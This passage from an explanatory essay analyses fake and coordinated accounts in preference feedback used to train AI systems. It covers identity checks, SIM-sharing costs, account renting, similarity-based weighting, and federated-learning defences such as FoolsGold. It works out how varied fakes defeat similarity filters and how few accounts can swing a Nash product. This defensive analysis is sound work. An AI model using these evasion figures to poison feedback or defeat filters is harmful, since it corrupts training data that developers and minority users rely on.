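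Biometric systems look for duplicates by comparing each newcomer's scan with the scans of everyone already enrolled, so false alarms become more common as the system grows. Suppose the scans of two different people match once in a billion comparisons. With 100 million people enrolled, about one honest newcomer in ten would match someone already enrolled. According to Adler and colleagues, some governments also restricted data collection by Worldcoin, a private proof-of-personhood system, because they believed it broke local law. They later lifted some of the restrictions.

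Proof of personhood doesn't have to involve biometrics. Maleki and colleagues mention "pseudonym parties", where people get an identity by turning up in person. If all the parties were held at the same time, they would meet Douceur's requirement that identities be tested simultaneously, since nobody could attend two of them.

### When one phone number supports several accounts

Even with a correct price list, a developer can overestimate what a cheat pays per account, because one resource may support several accounts. Maleki and colleagues call this identity amortization. Suppose a resource costs K and supports up to s accounts, and each account also has a cost c that can't be shared. If every account needs its own resource, g accounts cost g(K + c). If accounts can share, they cost K⌈g/s⌉ + gc, where ⌈g/s⌉ is the number of resources needed.

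Maleki and colleagues' main example uses prices that Google researchers and others published in 2014. A verification code for one account cost $0.14, and a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42. Many abusive accounts shared a number with at least four others, so Maleki and colleagues assume that one card supports five accounts. Each account also needed an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which together cost about half a cent. With a separate code for each, 60 accounts cost $8.74. With twelve shared SIM cards, they cost $2.02 at the lowest card price and $5.38 at the highest, so pricing each account separately overstates the cost of the attack by a factor of 4.3 or 1.6.

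These prices are old, and the study calculates costs instead of observing attacks. When Maleki and colleagues used American and British code prices from 2024–25 but kept the old SIM prices, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 4.3. Market prices provide some support, since the cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents at the time of the original study, less than the 14.6 cents it cost to verify one separately.

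For a Nash product with 999 honest opponents, the price of 14.6 cents per account seems to deter anyone with less than about $146 at stake. With shared SIM cards at the lower price, an account costs 3.4 cents and the threshold drops to about $34. Someone whose SIM card has room for another account pays only the half cent, so an extra account is worthwhile with about $6 at stake, not counting the work of answering.

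Raising the price of a code can make things worse. When SIM cards are at the higher price, honest users buy single codes and cheats buy cards, so only honest users pay the increase. A limit of three accounts per number works better, because it removes everything cheats save by buying cards without charging people who have one account. However, it inconveniences people with a good reason to keep several accounts on one number. At the lower SIM price, the limit would have to be one account per number.

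Sellers also save by using one number on many services. Anton Dek says a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and vendors recover its cost on popular apps and then profit from the rest. Maleki and colleagues' calculation covers one service at a time, so it leaves out this saving. A small annotation platform may be cheap to attack because a vendor has already covered the cost of the SIM card by selling Facebook verifications.

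### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that lets someone show a website that she is a person without revealing who she is. An issuer, such as a tax office, first checks that the applicant is real and hasn't already received one. The holder then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, to show a website that she has a valid credential that hasn't been used there before. The website receives only a pseudonym that works nowhere else. Even if the website and the issuer pool their records, they can't use the credential to link her activity to her.

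The design relies on the fact that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. It suits the Nash product well because it enforces a limit per person without keeping a list of names. It doesn't reveal where anyone lives, though, so a developer who also wants regional weights needs a second credential for residence.

One person can still hold several credentials, one from each issuer. Adler and colleagues prefer this to having a single issuer, which could decide alone who takes part. Suppose a developer combines preferences by the Nash product and accepts three issuers, and 10% of people want B. If they all collect three credentials and everyone else collects one, B's share rises to 25%. This distortion is large, but the limit of three credentials per person caps it, whereas phone checks set no such limit.

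In 2024, personhood credentials were mostly a proposal. Adler and colleagues named British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant implementation and the European Union's digital wallets as related work. New systems don't necessarily adopt similar credentials. In January 2026, the ERC-8004 protocol began giving AI agents public identities on blockchains, where clients can rate them. Anyone can join, and although owners are banned from rating their own agents, they can do so from another wallet.

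Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that faking or ruining an agent's reputation on three blockchains typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. They flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers on each blockchain as coordinated Sybils. Removing those reviewers left 87% of the rated agents on the worst affected blockchain with no valid feedback. The flags are based on patterns of behaviour, so some may be wrong. Price alone doesn't explain how many reviewers were flagged, since the most expensive blockchain had more of them than one of the cheaper ones.

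### Real people with borrowed opinions

Every check confirms at most that a real person stands behind an account. It can't confirm that the account reports what that person wants.

Buying or renting accounts is the most direct way around an identity check. Suppose 999 people want A and one wants B, and having B all the time is worth $1 million to her. If a supporter of A rents her his account, B's share rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is worth $1,000 to her. If having A all the time is worth $50 to him, the deal costs him 5 cents, so any rent between 5 cents and $1,000 leaves them both better off. A larger population doesn't remove the reason to trade, because it shrinks her gain and his loss in the same proportion.

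Rented accounts don't have diminishing returns either, because each one moves the same 0.1% of cases from A to B. She could rent 499 of them at $20 each and get half of all cases for about $10,000. Each lender would accept, since his own loan costs him only 5 cents, but all the loans together would cost each lender about $25.

There is already a market for verified accounts. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that advertises TikTok accounts that have passed real-name verification. Adler and colleagues expect that if services let one credential verify any number of accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, where people prove their personhood and hand the account to a bot. They recommend that credentials expire or that holders prove themselves again periodically. This makes renting a credential less convenient, but it also inconveniences honest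 users, and a lender can come back for each renewal.

Coordinated voting doesn't require anyone to give up an account. If 500 employees sign up at their company's request and report that they want B, while 999 other people support A, B's share is about a third. Each account belongs to a different real person, and some of the employees may truly want B. An identity check can't distinguish them from 500 strangers who happen to agree.

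A real person can also let an AI system answer for them. This adds no accounts, but it can shift the result if many people use the same system. Suppose 1,000 annotators are evenly divided between A and B, and 400 of them, also evenly divided, let an assistant that always picks A make their comparisons. B's share drops from 50% to 30%, although every annotator passed the check and nobody meant to cheat. Adler and colleagues admit that a service may struggle to notice when someone signs up with a credential and then delegates to an AI agent.

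### People who can't pass

An identity check also changes the outcome by keeping some people out. The Nash product has no factor for someone who can't register, so the rule doesn't account for how the outcome affects her.

Suppose 10% of people want B and the rest want A, but only 60% of B's supporters can pass the check, compared with 95% of A's. B's share falls from 10% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.855), or 6.6%. The developer would get the same result by admitting everyone and giving each supporter of A about 1.6 accounts.

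According to Adler and colleagues, around 850 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, have no official identification document. They mention refugees, who may struggle to get or keep a credential. Others have documents but may be afraid to use them. Someone who wants an assistant to answer questions that her government forbids has more reason than most to avoid an identity check, even one that protects her anonymity. If people like her stay away, the check excludes one side from the disputes in which a minority needs its share.

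If few people in a region have identity documents, group weights can restore the region's total weight. But the people with documents then speak for those without them, and a fake account gains more influence there, as it does in any group with few accounts relative to its weight.

An identity check can improve or worsen the result, depending on how many fake accounts it stops and which real users it excludes. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 users wanted B, and 300 extra accounts raised B's share from 10% to 12.6%. Suppose a document check stops all 300 but also excludes 30% of B's supporters and 5% of everyone else. B's share is then 700/9,250, or 7.6%. This is 2.4 percentage points below the honest result, almost as large an error as the 2.6 points the fake accounts had added.

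## Spotting and limiting fake annotators from their answers

Developers who can't check identities, or whose checks miss some fakes, have to find fake annotators from their answers alone. Accounts with one owner often answer alike, so most methods look for similar answers. But honest people who agree also answer alike, and the Nash product is meant to count each of them in full.

### What reports can't reveal

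*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves a limit on how accurately a rule can judge a fact from reports alone. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be the correct answer to a question, each report is correct with probability p, and two reports both answer yes. If the reports were made independently, the probability that yes is correct is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability is still p. With p = 0.7, these values are 0.845 and 0.70. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them, even if p is known.

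The proof resembles the earlier argument about two electorates that send the same eighteen reports, but it defines a copy differently. For Bara, a report adds nothing if the others already contain its information, whoever wrote it. If thirty people judge a medical answer after reading the same article, their verdicts may be little better evidence than one verdict. But if the same thirty people say which tone they like, the Nash product should count all thirty, wherever they got their taste. Discounting reports for a shared source therefore makes sense for questions of fact, while reports of preference should be discounted only when they have the same owner.

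Many reports about the same fact can add little more information than one. Bara had a small language model read short memos about a fictional company's revenue, and combined its estimates as if they were independent. With one report per memo, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. If reports have a correlation of ρ, m of them are worth m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones. The measured errors imply a ρ of about 0.81, so 32 reports were worth about 1.2. Annotators who all let the same AI system judge facts for them could add equally little information.

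Different answers can also come from one source. In another of Bara's tests, each of 200 fictional cases had four reports, based on either one source or four, with explanations worded either alike or differently. Software that grouped the reports by the similarity of their explanations found 1.4 more groups on average when the wording differed, but only 0.04 more when there were four sources instead of one. At every similarity threshold, it either merged at least 84% of the pairs with different sources but similar wording, or separated at least 84% of the pairs with the same source but different wording. Bara chose the wordings to create this conflict, so the test doesn't measure how often grouping by similarity gives wrong results in ordinary use.

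### Giving near-copies less weight

A developer can reduce the weight of reports that resemble each other instead of deleting suspicious accounts. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out conditions for such weights. Under these conditions, every report gets some weight, and reports in symmetrical positions get the same weight. Small changes to the reports change the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy affects only the weights of reports close to it.

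Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that works with any measure of distance between reports:

1. Choose a distance r and link all reports that are at most r apart.
2. Put linked reports in the same class if they have exactly the same links to all other reports.
3. Give every class the same total weight, divided equally among its members.
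4. Average the resulting weights over all values of r from zero to a limit α.

Exact copies always fall into the same class, so a thousand of them together weigh as much as one. Near-copies fall into the same class for most values of r. In a simulated news feed of 26 posts, an attacker added 20 variants of one post. When every post counted equally, the variants had close to half of the total weight. The new weights reduced their share to about that of a few independent posts.

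In further simulations, adding variants stopped increasing the campaign's share once it reached a level roughly proportional to the variants' spread. The proven limit is much weaker. If the variants lie within a distance ρ of the original and the method averages evenly over r, the limit includes the term 2n²ρ/α for n original posts. With 1,000 posts, it guarantees nothing unless ρ is less than α/2,000,000.

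A developer could use these weights as exponents in a weighted Nash product. In the ten-user example, however, the nine people who want A send identical reports and form one class, while the dissenter forms another. Each class has half the weight, so B's share rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The dissenter can't gain by copying her account, but she already has five times her proportional share.

The simulated feed had the same problem, because six similar posts from independent users also lost weight. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that any protection against redundancy must reduce the weight of genuine agreement if it looks the same as coordinated agreement. This may be acceptable in a news feed, where readers don't need to see an opinion six times, but in a Nash product it removes the proportionality that is the main reason for using the rule.

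### Looking for shared accidents

Comparisons can help expose fake annotators in a way that approval ballots can't, because people with the same taste don't make the same choice every time. Suppose every annotator picks A over B 75% of the time. Two of them agree on a given comparison with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and on all of 20 comparisons with a probability of about 1 in 12,000. Two accounts that match on all 20 are therefore suspicious, even if their overall preference is common. Since this kind of test relies on matches in the random variation between answers, it doesn't reduce the weight of honest annotators who share a preference.

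The test works only if all the annotators have answered enough of the same comparisons. Among 1,000 honest annotators there are 499,500 pairs, and about 41 of these pairs would give identical answers to 20 comparisons by chance. With 40 comparisons, almost certainly none would.

Looking for matching answers is a less reliable way to spot duplicate accounts when annotators are consistent. If each annotator picks A 95% of the time, two honest people will match on all of 20 comparisons 14% of the time. Honest people who consult the same AI system may match too, and someone with several accounts will escape notice if they make each account's answers vary independently.

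### Merging linked accounts

A developer can also merge accounts that seem to belong together before counting them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study this for payments to people who supply training data. The payments follow the Shapley value, which gives each supplier her average contribution over all the orders in which they could arrive.

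Suppose two suppliers' data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each receives 1/2. If one of them splits her data between two accounts, all three accounts are needed and each receives 1/3, so her total payment rises to 2/3.

In a quotient mechanism, the developer groups linked accounts into clusters, calculates a payment for each cluster, and divides it among the members. Burnat and Davidson tested this on artificial data from eight suppliers. The table shows the factor by which one supplier's payment changed when she used several accounts, averaged over 50 runs.

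| How accounts are merged | Different data in three accounts | Near-copies spread over accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| By true owner | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| By similar data, strict threshold | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| By similar data, loose threshold | 1.84 | 1.25 |

Merging by similarity worked against copies but not against a supplier who split her data into three different parts, because nothing in the data linked the parts. Detecting her would require other evidence, such as payment details or patterns of account use.

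The loose threshold made the first attack more profitable because it put honest suppliers in the same clusters as the fakes. If a cluster's payment is divided equally, someone clustered with four honest people raises her share from 1/5 to 3/7 by using three accounts. The right threshold also depended on the material. For near-copies of images, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain, but for news texts, thresholds of 0.95 and above left it at 1.78.

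These results concern payments, so they apply to the Nash product only by analogy. The equivalent would be to give each cluster a weight of 1, whatever its size. Suppose nine people want A, and one person with nine accounts wants B.

| How accounts are merged | Weight for A | Weight for B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| By true owner | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| By similar answers, when the fakes are identical | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
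| By similar answers, when the fakes differ | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the nine accounts differ in ways that don't affect the choice between A and B. The software then merges the honest people and leaves the fakes separate, so the attacker does better than she would if nobody were looking for fakes.

### When fakes adapt to the filter

A similar reversal occurred in an experiment on federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model by sending model updates instead of their data. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, simulated ten hospitals that trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Fake hospitals joined in the tenth of 50 rounds and made up between 17% and 60% of participants.

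Each model's score in the experiment was the probability that it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the undisturbed models scored between 0.87 and 0.89. The table shows the scores when ten fakes made up half of the participants.

| Defence | Identical fakes | Slightly varied fakes | Strongly varied fakes | Fakes using real records with outcomes reversed |
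|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the updates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours | below 0.5 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold, which gives similar updates less weight | 0.89 | 0.89 | failed | 0.89 |

The FoolsGold filter worked against identical fakes even when they made up 60% of participants. But it failed against just five strongly varied fakes, and the score fell to 0.46. The honest hospitals' updates resembled each other because they contained the same medical patterns, so the filter misclassified the hospitals as copies. Within 16 rounds of joining, the five fakes' share of the total weight rose from a third to 100%.

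The median worked as long as fakes were a minority. With five identical fakes, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.57 for a plain average. When at least half the participants were fake, the median, Krum and a trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging) all failed against identical fakes.

Checking credentials before accepting updates kept the score at 0.87, however many fakes tried to join, but it did not protect against real hospitals that cheated. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes, the average score fell to 0.41. Adding the median to the credential check kept it at 0.89.

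Each figure comes from only three to five runs. The task also suits these filters better than preference data would, because the hospitals were all predicting the same facts, and one that differed sharply from the rest was probably wrong. In preference data, an annotator who differs sharply may belong to the minority that the Nash product is meant to protect.

### Medians, trimming and control questions

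Medians and trimming don't penalise people for agreeing, but they do penalise small minorities. A median leaves the dissenter among ten users with nothing, as it did in the strategyproof training method. If a developer instead drops the account with the lowest utility under each mix before multiplying, the rule always shows A, because A gives the nine others a utility of 1 and the rule drops the dissenter. A developer who trims 10% of accounts to guard against fakes also removes every minority of up to 10%.

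Control questions have known answers and test whether an annotator is paying attention. Suppose a developer asks ten questions with two options each and requires eight correct answers. Someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, while an honest annotator who is right 95% of the time passes about 99% of the time. This filter leaves an honest bloc almost intact and removes most accounts that answer at random.

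However, a fake annotator who wants to promote B can pass the control questions by answering them honestly, and misreport only on the questions she cares about. The developer can't use those disputed questions as controls, because treating one side's answer as correct would exclude everyone on the other side.

### Fake feedback on AI systems

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that annotators who understand how a developer combines their answers can influence the result through the labels they give and the comparisons they choose to provide. The blockchain ratings of AI agents that Xiong and colleagues studied provide field evidence that people fake feedback on AI systems.

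One study examined more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains from early 2026 to 13 May. The share of reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes is a poor guide to how many agents' scores fakes affect. That share was higher on Ethereum than on BNB Smart Chain, but the flagged reviewers had affected the scores of only 26% of rated agents on Ethereum, compared with 81% on BNB Smart Chain.

Removing the flagged ratings left many agents with no valid feedback, so a developer who filtered training data this strictly might have too few reports on some topics to represent anyone. The study covers open marketplaces where ratings can attract customers, so its percentages don't measure how common fakes are among paid annotators.

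### Limiting the pull of one account

Similarity filters don't address the Nash product's sensitivity to reports near zero. This sensitivity is greatest when the developer must choose one behaviour for everyone. A few accounts that report almost no utility for an option can then outweigh many honest accounts.

Suppose 1,000 honest users value behaviour A at 1 and B at 0.5. Switching from A to B lowers the sum of their logarithms by 1,000 × ln 2, or 693. Each fake account that values B at 1 and A at one in a million raises the sum by 13.8, so 51 of them can impose B. A single fake account is enough if it reports zero for A. If the rule instead maximised the sum of utilities, with reports limited to between 0 and 1, imposing B would take 501 fake accounts.

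A robust version must therefore limit how far one account can change the total. Suppose the developer first rescales every report so that the fallback counts as 0 and the person's favourite behaviour as 1. The rule then replaces log u with

log(δ + (1 − δ)u),

where δ is a small positive number. This expression always lies between log δ and 0, so no account can change the comparison between two behaviours by more than log(1/δ). With δ = 0.01, the most one account can do is 4.6.

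The limit also takes something from honest minorities. If a fraction m of users want only B, the rest want only A and the rule can mix the two, B's share becomes

(m − (1 − m)δ)/(1 − δ).

This equals m when δ is zero and reaches zero when δ equals m/(1 − m). The table shows the number of fakes needed to impose B on the 1,000 users in the first example, and the share that a 10% minority receives in the second.

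| δ | Fakes needed to impose B | Share of a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 0.001 | 101 | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | 149 | 9.2% |
| 0.05 | 216 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 260 | 1.1% |
| Sum of utilities | 501 | 0% |

Most of the protection comes from a very small δ. Raising it from zero to 0.001 increases the number of fakes needed from 1 to 101 and takes about a tenth of a percentage point from the minority. Raising it further adds less protection and takes more from the minority. The developer has to keep δ well below the size of the smallest group that should have a say, because δ = 0.001 leaves a minority of one in 1,000 with almost nothing.

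A limit is also useful when the developer trains a mixed behaviour in small steps. If the current mix shows A in 99.9% of cases, an account that wants only B has a utility of 0.001. Each small step towards B then raises the logarithm of that account's utility about 1,000 times as much as it lowers the logarithm for an account that wants only A. One fake account can therefore offset about 1,000 honest users who want only A, until B's share grows. With δ = 0.01, it can offset about 90.

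Unlike the similarity filters, this limit doesn't reduce the weight of people who agree, so an honest bloc keeps its influence. For the same reason, it doesn't stop someone from gaining influence by opening more accounts. If the dissenter among ten users has nine accounts, B's share is one half for any δ below 1, the same as without the limit.
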